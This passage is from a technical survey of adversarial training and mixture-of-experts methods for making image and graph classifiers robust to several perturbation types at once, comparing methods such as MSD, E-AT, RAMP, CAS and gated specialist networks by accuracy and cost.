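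MSD was also easier to tune. Maini and colleagues trained many MNIST networks with different settings, and nearly all scored above 50% under gradient-based attacks. Adding one attack that doesn't use gradients changed the ranking, with only 10% of the MAX settings giving a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the MSD settings gave more than 50%. The MSD network had fewer thresholding filters, which probably explains much of the difference. Maini and colleagues had to strengthen the ℓ1 attack by hand to get reasonable results from the other two methods, using a larger radius for AVG and more restarts for MAX.

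### The cost of running several attacks

MAX and AVG run one full attack per perturbation type, so the computation they need grows in proportion to the number of types. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) timed the methods on ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image network. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 151 seconds with ℓ∞ attacks alone, 466 with MAX and 306 with MSD. MSD is faster than MAX because it computes one gradient per step and uses it for all three trial steps.

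Training took even longer with the methods as first published, because they used long attacks, with 50 steps per image for MSD and 20 for AVG. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, put the total training time at 6 to 10 times that for a single perturbation type. They thought this was why nobody had applied the methods to large datasets such as ImageNet.

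Patil and colleagues' own method, SNAP, trains on ℓ∞ attacks alone and adds random noise to the input. It relies on a side effect of adversarial training. In an undefended ResNet-18, the damaging changes under the three norms pointed in different directions, spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 input dimensions. After ℓ∞ training, all three lay mostly within the same 250 dimensions. The researchers reasoned that noise around the ℓ∞ attack could therefore cover much of what the other attacks do. SNAP fixes the total amount of noise and learns how to distribute it over the input values.

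SNAP added about 10% to the training time of four ℓ∞ training methods and raised their CIFAR-10 union accuracy by 14 to 20 points, from starting values between roughly 15% and 20%. The resulting networks were still well below MSD, which reached 47.0% at nearly the same radii. SNAP also slows each prediction, because the classifier has to average its output over random draws of the noise.

### Two norms that cover a third

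Croce and Hein reduced the computation needed for training by leaving out the ℓ2 attack. Their argument uses the convex hull of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ regions, which contains every weighted average of a change from one region and a change from the other. A linear classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum of the input values. A weighted average of two changes shifts that sum by the same weighted average of their separate effects. If no ℓ1 or ℓ∞ change within the radii can flip the decision, no weighted average of them can either, so the classifier is robust in the whole hull.

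The hull contains a surprisingly large ℓ2 ball. Let w be the classifier's weights and m its margin, the change in the weighted sum needed to flip the decision. The most that each attacker can change the sum is:

- ℓ∞ attacker with radius ε∞: ε∞ · Σ|wᵢ|
- ℓ1 attacker with radius ε₁: ε₁ · max|wᵢ|
- ℓ2 attacker with radius ε₂: ε₂ · √(Σwᵢ²)

If the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attackers fail, then Σ|wᵢ| is below m/ε∞ and max|wᵢ| is below m/ε₁. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed max|wᵢ| · Σ|wᵢ|, so √(Σwᵢ²) is below m/√(ε₁ε∞). An ℓ2 attacker with radius √(ε₁ε∞) therefore fails too. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, this radius is √(12 × 0.0314), or about 0.61. The usual ℓ2 radius is only 0.5, so an ℓ2 attacker at that radius fails whenever the other two do.

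For a nonlinear classifier, the guarantee is much weaker because it covers only changes inside one of the two regions. The shortest change outside both regions alters one value by just over 8/255 and spreads the rest of a total change of 12 evenly over the other 3,071 values. Its ℓ2 length is about 0.22, less than half the usual radius.

Common neural networks are piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein conjectured that the larger figure would hold approximately for them. They tested this by training with several pairs of radii, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. Every pair has the same product, so the hull calculation predicts the same ℓ2 robustness for all of them, while the union alone guarantees between 0.13 and 0.44, depending on the pair. The measured ℓ2 robustness was similar for all pairs, which supports the hull calculation.

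The shortcut of training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ alone fails when the ℓ2 radius is well above 0.61. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. The network trained with the shortcut had a union accuracy of 25.5%, while one trained with MAX, which also trains on ℓ2, reached 35.6%.

### Fine-tuning with the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein call their method extreme norm adversarial training, or E-AT. For each batch of training images it runs either the ℓ1 or the ℓ∞ attack, so it costs about as much as training against one type. The probability of choosing the ℓ1 attack is

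e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

where e₁ and e∞ are the recent error rates under the two attacks. E-AT measures them on batches it has already attacked, so it needs no extra attacks. If a network has error rates of 90% under ℓ1 and 50% under ℓ∞, for instance, E-AT chooses ℓ1 for about 64% of batches. The weaker side gets more training because it has the most influence on union accuracy.

E-AT can train a network from scratch, but Croce and Hein mainly used it to fine-tune networks that already resisted one norm. They began with an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 whose union accuracy was 7.7% and fine-tuned it for three passes through the data. The table compares the results with those of training the same architecture from scratch, at the usual radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch. The time listed is for one pass of fine-tuning.

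| Method | Union accuracy from scratch (%) | Union accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 40.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| AVG | 40.1 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 44.0 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 43.9 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 42.4 | 42.2 | 160 |

After fine-tuning, E-AT matched MAX and MSD to within the variation between repeated runs, with a third to a half of the computation. When trained from scratch, it was about 1.5 points behind them. Choosing among the norms at random also did fairly well, and using the hull argument and adaptive probabilities together added only one to two points.

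MSD no longer outperforms MAX in these results. Maini and colleagues had measured 34.9% for MAX on the same architecture with a slightly smaller ℓ∞ radius, while Croce and Hein got 44.0%. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from how well each method was set up. This fits the theory, in which MSD has no advantage over MAX if MAX's separate attacks are good enough.

Fine-tuning makes it practical to train very large networks against several attack types. Croce and Hein took a WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network that had been trained on ℓ∞ attacks with extra images, and fine-tuned it for three passes with E-AT. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. Fine-tuning the same network on ℓ1 attacks alone raised ℓ1 accuracy further, to 70.2%, but reduced ℓ∞ accuracy to 33.9%.

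On ImageNet, they used radii of 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. The hull radius is then √(255 × 4/255) = 2, the same as the ℓ2 radius. One pass of E-AT raised the union accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 from 0.0% to 21.7% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 62.9% to 58.0%. Patil and colleagues had reported 32% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but with radii of 2/255, 2 and 72, which allow much smaller ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations.

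The initial network has to be robust to some type of perturbation already. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an undefended network in the same way, its robustness wasn't competitive and its accuracy on unaltered images was low.

### Keeping old robustness while adding new

Fine-tuning on a new norm quickly erodes robustness to the old one. Jiang and Singh found that an ℓ∞-trained network lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness during the first pass, both with ℓ1 attacks alone and with E-AT. Their method, RAMP, tries to prevent this with a technique called logit pairing. (Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.)

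RAMP first picks the two perturbation types whose permitted regions have the largest volumes. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii these are ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It runs both attacks on every image in a batch, then selects the images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. For those images, it penalizes any difference between the class probabilities under the two attacks:

L_KL = the mean over the selected images of Σⱼ pⱼ · log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

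Here pⱼ is the probability of class j under the ℓ∞ attack and qⱼ is its probability under the ℓ1 attack. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "dog" a probability of 80% under the ℓ∞ attack. The penalty is about 0.53 if the network gives "dog" 30% under the ℓ1 attack, and about 0.03 if it gives 70%. The network therefore learns to treat the ℓ1 version of an image like the ℓ∞ version it already gets right.

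The full loss is L_max + λ · L_KL, where L_max is the MAX loss over the two attacks and λ sets the strength of the pairing.

When training from scratch, RAMP also uses gradient projection to preserve accuracy on unaltered images. In each round, it trains one copy of the network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones, then compares the two changes in weights layer by layer. If the angle between them is less than 90°, RAMP keeps the change from unaltered images, multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Otherwise, it discards that change for the layer. It then adds half of what it kept and half of the change from attacked images to the previous weights. In a test with ℓ∞ attacks alone, gradient projection raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and left accuracy on unaltered images about the same.

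Jiang and Singh also fine-tuned larger networks that had already been trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The table gives accuracies in percent at the usual radii for each dataset. The two WideResNets had been trained with extra images, and XCiT-S is the only vision transformer.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered images, E-AT | Unaltered images, RAMP | Union, E-AT | Union, RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
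| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 41.6 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 51.6 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2 | 55.6 | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4 | 66.0 | 23.4 | 29.1 |

RAMP had higher union accuracy in every row. On ImageNet, its accuracy on unaltered images was more than two points lower, and its gain in union accuracy came entirely from ℓ1. XCiT-S improved from 23.8% to 30.0% against ℓ1 attacks but became less accurate against the other two norms.

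The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from logit pairing. RAMP runs two attacks on every image and trains on the worse one, while E-AT runs only one, so some improvement would be likely even without the pairing. RAMP and MAX mostly differed little in the experiments where Jiang and Singh included MAX. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP scored 44.6% and MAX 44.0%, and each figure varied by more than half a point between runs. With an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, fine-tuning gave 36.9% for RAMP and 36.6% for MAX. The largest gap was 59.1% for RAMP to 56.4% for MAX, for training from scratch with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

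One comparison of RAMP with E-AT also depends on whose E-AT results are used. Jiang and Singh trained a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch and got 45.8% with the best version of RAMP and 44.0% with their own implementation of E-AT, but Croce and Hein had reported 46.4% for E-AT on that architecture.

RAMP takes about twice as long as E-AT and roughly 70% to 85% as long as MAX. On ResNet-18, a pass took 78 seconds with E-AT, 157 with RAMP and 219 with MAX. RAMP seems to benefit more than E-AT from longer fine-tuning. Between five and fifteen passes, RAMP's union accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 43.6% to 44.9%, while E-AT's stayed at about 43%.

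### Letting a bandit choose among 21 attacks

The extra computation MAX requires is a nuisance with three norms but prohibitive with twenty perturbation types, and no hull argument applies to fog or wood grain. Wang and colleagues, who had attributed the failure of sequential fine-tuning to parameter drift, designed Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) for this situation. CAS runs one attack per training step and learns which one to run. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, the 2026 version of their work, applies it to the three norms and 18 other perturbation types, such as snow, blur and JPEG distortion.

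CAS treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide plays between machines that have paid well and machines that still need testing. Here each machine is a perturbation type, and the reward for training on type v has two parts.

The first part is the type's own recent progress. CAS fits a line to the logarithm of the loss over the last few steps that used type v. The reward is the downward slope, multiplied by a weight w_v that reflects how much the user cares about the type. The logarithm makes types with very different losses comparable.

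The second part estimates the effect on every other type k:

Σₖ wₖ · (share of recent steps that used v) · log(previous loss under k / latest loss under k)

The "recent steps" are those between the last two times that CAS trained on type k. Suppose the loss under fog fell from 2.0 to 1.6 between two fog steps, and 40% of the steps in that interval used ℓ2. The logarithm of 2.0/1.6 is about 0.22, so ℓ2 gets a credit of about 0.09 times the weight for fog. If the loss had risen, ℓ2 would have gotten a penalty. This calculation needs no extra attacks, but it is crude because it assigns credit in proportion to how often each type was used. A type that did nothing for fog gets as much credit as an equally frequent type that caused the whole improvement.

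If R_v is the total reward, N_v the number of times that CAS has chosen type v, and N the number of choices so far, the selection score is:

exp(α · R_v) + √(2 · log N / N_v)

CAS picks each type with a probability proportional to this score times w_v. The first term favours types with high rewards. How strongly it does so depends on α, which Wang and colleagues set to 10. The second term favours types that CAS has rarely tried. After 1,000 choices, this term is about 1.2 for a type chosen 10 times and about 0.4 for one chosen 100 times.

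Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks for ten passes and compared CAS with several other methods, including PCGrad, which computes the gradients for all attacks at every step and removes the parts that conflict. The table gives the weighted average robust accuracy over all 21 types, in percent, and the time averaged over the three datasets. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street.

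| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | – |
| Random choice (SAT) | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| AVG | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |

CAS did about as well as PCGrad in a twentieth of the time. It was also 0.5 to 0.6 points more accurate on unaltered images than any other method. However, most of the time saved comes from running only one attack per step, and choosing attacks at random also does this. CAS beat random choice by about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is roughly the variation between runs, and by 1.9 points on SVHN.

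A test of α also suggests that the rewards matter little on CIFAR-10. Setting α to 1 makes the choice much less sensitive to the rewards, but average robust accuracy was 51.7%, nearly the same as at the chosen setting of 10. At α = 50, it fell to 50.8%.

The averages also depend on how the types are weighted. On CIFAR-10, each norm has a weight of 6 and each of the other types a weight of 1, so the three norms together count as much as the other 18 types. CAS was better than random choice on those 18 types (50.7% versus 49.0%) and worse on the norms (52.9% versus 53.8%).

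### Where union accuracy stands

At the usual radii on CIFAR-10, six methods for training a ResNet-18 from scratch give union accuracies between 40.1% and 44.6%. The network and training data have a larger effect than the method. With RAMP fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reaches about 43%, and a much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images reaches 53.3%.

The 2026 results for CAS are averages, so they can't be compared with these figures. S2O, a 2022 method that Jin and colleagues extended in 2026, adds a penalty to adversarial training that discourages correlations among a network's weights. Their theoretical analysis implies that such correlations widen the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. They found that S2O improves robustness both alone and when combined with other adversarial training methods, so adding it to the multi-norm methods might improve their results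 too.

Larger networks seem to have more room for improvement. For ResNet-18, the ceiling is 48.1%, the accuracy of the ℓ∞ specialist against its own attack, which is the lowest such figure among the specialists. The best union accuracy, 44.6%, is only 3.5 points below that. The ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.6% against ℓ∞ before fine-tuning, about 12 points above the union accuracy RAMP achieved with it. Some of that gap may be due to fine-tuning for only three passes, since longer fine-tuning helped RAMP on the smaller network.

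## Can a gate choose among specialist networks?

A single network trained against several perturbation types is usually less robust to each type than a specialist trained against that type alone. Keeping the specialists separate avoids this loss but requires combining their outputs into one prediction, which a trained gate can do better than plain averaging. Reported union accuracy is also higher for some gated systems than for jointly trained networks, but the gain depends on how hard the gate is to mislead, and several tests of this were weak.

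### Why averaging can fail

Suppose an ℓ1 attacker alters a picture of a dog, and three specialist networks classify it as a dog or a frog. The ℓ1 specialist gives "dog" a probability of 0.60, the ℓ2 specialist 0.45 and the ℓ∞ specialist 0.10. The mean is about 0.38, so an ensemble that averages them outputs "frog". A majority vote also fails, because two of the three networks output "frog". Using the most confident network fails too, because the ℓ∞ specialist gives "frog" a probability of 0.90.

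A gate could rescue the prediction by giving more weight to the ℓ1 specialist. If that specialist gets a weight of w and the other two split the rest equally, the probability of "dog" is

0.60 · w + 0.275 · (1 − w)

where 0.275 is the mean of 0.45 and 0.10. This exceeds 0.5 only if w is above about 69%. A gate that merely leans towards the right specialist, with a weight of 60%, still gets the picture wrong.

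The attacker can also target the gate. With w at 80%, "dog" has a probability of 0.535 and the system is right. If the attacker lowers w to 65%, the probability falls to 0.486 and the system fails, even though no specialist's output has changed.

### Mixture of Robust Experts

Researchers call a gate and the networks it combines a mixture of experts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*, built one for CIFAR-10 from these ResNet-18 networks:

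- one trained on unaltered images
- two trained against ℓ2 attacks, with radii of 0.5 and 1.0
- two trained against ℓ∞ attacks, with radii of 6/255 and 8/255
- two trained on foggy images and two on snowy ones, each at two strengths

The gate is another ResNet-18, with one output score gᵢ(x) for each specialist. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the system's output is the weighted sum of the specialists' outputs Eᵢ(x):

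wᵢ = exp(gᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ(x))

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

In the dog example, the gate's score for the ℓ1 specialist would have to exceed each of the other two scores by about 1.5 to give it the 69% weight it needs. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every specialist has to run on every image. With nine specialists and the gate, one prediction takes about ten times the computation of a single ResNet-18.

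Xu and colleagues first trained the specialists separately. They then froze everything except each specialist's last layer and trained those layers together with the gate. This second stage is adversarial training with PGD attacks on the combined output, so the altered images can mislead the gate as well as the specialists. The attack type alternates during training. They designed this stage to avoid gradient masking. To cover a new perturbation type, the defender adds a specialist and repeats only this short second stage.

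The table compares the version without weather specialists to three methods for training a single network (MAX, AVG and MSD). Accuracies are in percent, and the radii are 1.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. DeepFool is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and RayS is a black-box attack that uses only predicted labels.

| Test | ℓ2 specialist | ℓ∞ specialist | MAX | AVG | MSD | MoRE |
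|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 80.73 | 81.28 | 69.96 | 71.87 | 76.21 | 81.75 |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 56.40 | 46.00 | 50.80 | 49.50 | 51.20 | 52.50 |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 53.40 | 54.80 | 49.50 | 49.00 | 50.20 | 50.60 |
| PGD ℓ2 | 47.97 | 35.57 | 44.13 | 43.21 | 43.92 | 48.75 |
| PGD ℓ∞ | 39.29 | 48.01 | 42.43 | 40.30 | 42.83 | 41.95 |
| RayS ℓ2 | 54.40 | 53.80 | 51.67 | 54.50 | 44.73 | 59.50 |
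| RayS ℓ∞ | 40.00 | 46.50 | 43.40 | 43.21 | 41.11 | 46.20 |

MoRE beats the other three methods in six of the seven rows, with a large lead on unaltered images. The exception is PGD ℓ∞, where MoRE scores 41.95%, MAX 42.43% and MSD 42.83%. This attack also lowers MoRE's accuracy the most, so it matters most for union accuracy.

Xu and colleagues give no union accuracies, but a method's union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest figure in its column. These upper limits are 42.4% for MAX, 42.0% for MoRE, 41.1% for MSD and 40.3% for AVG, so close that any of the four methods could have the highest union accuracy. Xu and colleagues also did not test ℓ1 attacks, which are often the most damaging to networks trained against ℓ∞. *Robust CurveMoE*, a later gated system, reports union accuracy over all three norms, and on CIFAR-100 it beats MSD by about three points.

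With the weather specialists included, MoRE scored 65.21% on fog and 61.97% on snow, compared with 60.75% and 53.04% for MAX. The separate fog and snow specialists scored 88.44% and 82.69% on their respective conditions, so the gate recovered only part of their performance. MoRE also scored lower than MAX under DeepFool ℓ∞, at 45.50% compared with 48.40%.

The result on unaltered images is similar. The network trained only on such images classified 95.25% of them correctly, compared with 83.12% for the full MoRE system, which includes a specialist of this kind. Joint adversarial training probably explains much of this gap. PGD reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, so any weight the gate gives this specialist helps an attacker.

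### Recognizing the perturbation type

MoRE's gate learns its weights from the final classification, but a gate can also be trained to identify the perturbation type. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) did this inside a single network in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which subtract a mean from each internal value and divide by a standard deviation, both estimated from the training data. Liu and colleagues kept four sets of these statistics, one each for unaltered images and ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A small gate at each layer estimates the probability of each type and averages the four normalized results, weighted by those probabilities.

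The method relies on the perturbation types being distinguishable. Liu and colleagues found clearly different means and variances for the four kinds of input, and proved for a linear classifier that the attacks produce different distributions. They reported gains of 10 to 20 points over earlier defences. However, they trained the gate on ordinary PGD images, not on images designed to make it misclassify the perturbation type.

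In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to separate networks. Their system, PROTECTOR, first classifies the perturbation type and then runs only the specialist for that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its accuracy against the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks was over 5% higher than earlier methods based on adversarial training achieved. PROTECTOR also improved robustness to a wider set of attacks that included spatial changes and recolouring.

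They argue that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the gate and fooling the specialist it selects. For example, an ℓ1 attacker who concentrates the whole budget on a few colour values leaves a recognizable pattern, so the gate sends the image to the ℓ1 specialist. If the attacker instead spreads the budget over the whole image to make it look like ℓ∞ noise, each value moves by only about one brightness step, and the ℓ∞ specialist was trained on changes of eight steps.

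This argument is convincing if the gate responds to the actual type of perturbation. But the gate is also a neural network, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. A small extra change to the image could then switch the predicted type without weakening the main attack much. With Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 specialists, an ℓ1 attacker who could send every image to the ℓ∞ specialist without weakening the attack would reduce accuracy from about 66% to about 16%.

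Even a perfect gate doesn't guarantee the best union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh note this limitation of their rule, which chooses a specialist by the black areas in rotated images and gives the best possible average accuracy.

The union accuracy depends on how much the two specialists' failures overlap. The ℓ∞ specialist has 71% accuracy and the rotation specialist about 83%, each against its own attack, so the union accuracy could be from about 54% to 71%. The MAX network reached 65.7%, so the rule could be better or worse than training one network.

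There is some reason to expect a result near the top of this range. In Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks, average and union accuracy were fairly close, so most images were classified correctly under either every attack type or none. Separately trained specialists may also tend to fail on the same difficult images, but this is less certain because they rely on different features.

### Soft weights or a single choice

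Running only one specialist saves computation, but a small change to the image can then switch the whole prediction to another network. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, prefer soft weights for this reason and argue that such weights also provide better gradients for adversarial training. Their system combines nine ResNet-18 networks, one trained on unaltered images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD. After training these networks separately, they train all nine and the gate together, whereas Xu and colleagues froze most of each specialist.

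Meymani and Razavi-Far report over 90% accuracy on unaltered images and better robustness than two earlier mixtures that select networks outright. The earlier systems were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft weights. The tests used several attack algorithms, but all were ℓ∞ attacks, so they covered only one perturbation type. In the batch normalization experiments, using only the most probable type worked about as well as mixing all four.

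Choosing a single network also makes testing harder. The choice stays the same under most tiny changes to the image and then jumps, so PGD can't use its gradient to mislead the gate. To test such a system properly, the attacker needs to replace the choice with a substitute, such as a smooth weighted average, while the attack runs.

### Attacks on the gate and attacks on the members

Researchers disagree about whether the gate or the networks behind it are the weak point. Most of their experiments use mixtures whose networks are not assigned perturbation types. The networks start with the same task, and the gate learns to divide the inputs among them.

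Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, trained such a mixture on CIFAR-10 with four ResNet-18 members. The gate was a single layer that selected one member per image. They computed ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255 in three ways:

- against the whole system
- against the members, with the gate's weights held fixed
- against the gate, with the members' outputs held fixed

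They then ran the whole system on each altered image. The table gives its accuracy in percent. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks that need no tuning by hand.

| Training | Attack | On the whole system | On the members | On the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| Ordinary | AutoAttack | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| Adversarial | PGD | 53.74 | 73.85 | 78.91 |
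| RT-ER | PGD | 69.09 | 75.71 | 72.28 |
| RT-ER | AutoAttack | 54.36 | 57.86 | 54.84 |

After ordinary training, attacks on the members were far more effective than attacks on the gate. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the members are the weak point, and suggested this is because they are more complex than the gate.

The 52.54% figure for the whole system is misleading because an attacker could reuse the images that fooled the members, so the real robust accuracy is at most 3.11%. The PGD attack behind the higher figure was evidently weak. Zhang and colleagues repeated it with a smooth average in place of the gate's single choice, but accuracy fell only to 46.02%, so the jumps in that choice explain little of the attack's weakness.

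Adversarial training of the mixture was unstable. Between passes 80 and 90 through the training data, accuracy on unaltered images fell by over 20 points. The gate had begun to send attacked images to a different member, which was less robust because it had received less of the adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, RT-ER, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

Here f₂ is the output of the member with the second-highest weight, and KL measures how much the attack δ changes that output. This member therefore also learns to resist the attack, in case the gate switches to it. A strength of β = 6 worked well, but at β = 9 the network's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

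With RT-ER, the difference in robustness between the gate and the members nearly disappeared. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 57.86% when the attack targeted the members and 54.84% when it targeted the gate. The members were therefore so weak in the first experiment mostly because they lacked adversarial training. The whole system's accuracy was 54.36% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.09% under PGD.

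Zhang and colleagues derived a radius within which an attacker cannot change the prediction. For a single mixture whose members give each class a score between 0 and 1, it comes to

m / Σᵢ [2rᵢ + aᵢ · (Lᵢ + Lᵢ′)]

Here m is the true class's lead over a rival class, and aᵢ is the weight of member i. An attack can change that weight at a rate of at most rᵢ, and it can change the member's scores for the true class and the rival at rates of at most Lᵢ and Lᵢ′. The guaranteed radius is the smallest value over all rivals.

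With three equally weighted members, a lead of 0.4, L = L′ = 1 and r = 0.1, the radius is 0.4/2.6, or about 0.15. If one member is ten times as sensitive, the radius shrinks to about 0.047. If the gate is ten times as sensitive instead, the radius shrinks to 0.05, so a sensitive gate can do about as much harm as a sensitive member. The formula requires a gate that changes gradually, so it doesn't cover one that jumps from one member to another, like the gate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

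They also combined an ordinary mixture and a robust one with fixed weights of 30% and 70%. This has the same problem as averaging. In a two-class task, if an attack drives the ordinary mixture's score for the true class to zero, the robust mixture must give that class more than 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, for the combination to classify the input correctly. The combination classified 89.81% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy was 33.64% when AutoAttack targeted the whole combination, but only 14.34% when it targeted the ordinary mixture. Training both mixtures together raised these two accuracies under attack to 54.55% and 45.55%. The lower figure in each pair is the better estimate of robustness.

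Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, found that the gate can be the weaker part even after adversarial training. They tested four video classifiers and a gate that selects one of them on short clips of human actions. Accuracy was about 50% on unaltered clips. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255.

| Target | Plain PGD (%) | Strengthened attack (%) |
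|---|---|---|
| Gate | 42.20 | 18.13 |
| Members | 31.98 | 28.11 |
| Whole system | 22.09 | 15.05 |
| Whole system and gate jointly | – | 4.95 |

Under plain PGD, the gate looks more robust than the members, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment. Under the strengthened attacks, it looks less robust than they do. These attacks favour directions in which the output changes steeply and adjust the step size for each video frame. The attack on the gate also pushes it towards the member it originally weighted least, since that member is probably the worst at handling the clip. The joint attack does this and also raises the loss of the whole system.

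Wang and colleagues then trained against these attacks in three stages per pass: first the gate, to keep its choice stable, then the weak members the attack had exposed, and finally the whole system. Accuracy under the joint attack rose to 33.96%, compared with about 5% to 6% after ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy under the attack on the gate was 51.87%, close to the 54.29% on unaltered clips.

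These experiments may understate the danger to a gate that chooses among specialists for different perturbation types. When all members have trained on the same kind of attack, a wrong choice may do little harm because the chosen member can often classify the input correctly anyway. An ℓ∞ specialist that receives an ℓ1 attack is much less likely to do so.

An attack on the gate can cause harm besides wrong answers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that pass each input to a main model or to one of several experts. They point out that an attacker can manipulate this allocation to send queries to expensive experts or overload a single expert.

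### Robust members that the gate doesn't use

A gate can also fail without being attacked, by underusing the most robust members. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced one block of a ResNet-18 with up to 32 parallel blocks and a gate, and trained the network adversarially on CIFAR-100. When they bypassed the gate and used one fixed block for every image, some blocks gave higher accuracy under PGD than the full gated network in three of five versions. The best reached about 25%, up to 7.5 points more than an ordinary ResNet-18. On unaltered images, the gate's choices usually gave higher accuracy than a fixed block.

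Pavlitska and colleagues attribute this to routing collapse. Blocks that receive more images early in training improve faster, so the gate sends them still more, and the other blocks hardly learn. A few blocks therefore get most of the adversarial training. An extra loss term that rewards even use of the blocks reduced the collapse and made the gated network more robust overall. The exceptionally robust blocks appeared with a different balancing term, which failed to prevent the collapse. Pavlitska and colleagues identified these blocks from test results, so a practical system would still need a way to find them beforehand.

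Mixtures for graph data have a similar problem. A graph neural network classifies items in a web of connections, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using each item's features and those of its neighbours. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, considered three kinds of attack on such networks:

- In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants small trigger patterns in the training data and labels the affected items with a chosen class. The trained network then assigns that class to any item with the trigger.
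- In an edge manipulation attack, the attacker adds or deletes connections.
- In a node injection attack, the attacker adds fake items.

About 20% of the members in an ordinary 48-member mixture resisted the backdoor when tested separately, meaning that the attack succeeded against them less than 20% of the time. But the gate sent fewer than 20% of the attacked items to these robust members, so it did no better than random choice.

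RGMoE changes both the members and the gate. It estimates how much each neighbouring item contributes to each member's result, and penalizes pairs of members that rely on the same neighbours. The penalty for a pair is max(0, s − m), where s is the cosine similarity between the two members' sets of contributions and m is the similarity allowed without penalty. For example, suppose m is 0.5 and an item has two neighbours, which contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the first member's result. If they contribute 0.8 and 0.2 to the second member's result, the similarity is 0.99 and the penalty is 0.49. If they contribute 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the similarity is 0.22 and there is no penalty. An attacker who corrupts the first neighbour would then mislead mainly the first member.

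The gate treats strong disagreement among the members as a sign of an attack. Most members are usually vulnerable, so the majority is likely to be wrong about an attacked item. RGMoE therefore trains the gate to rely less on members that agree with the others, which is the opposite of a majority vote. Feng and colleagues report better robustness than earlier defences against all three kinds of attack. The method needs some members that the attack doesn't affect, because an attack that fooled every member in the same way would cause no disagreement for the gate to detect.

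## Can specialists share weights instead of being separate networks?

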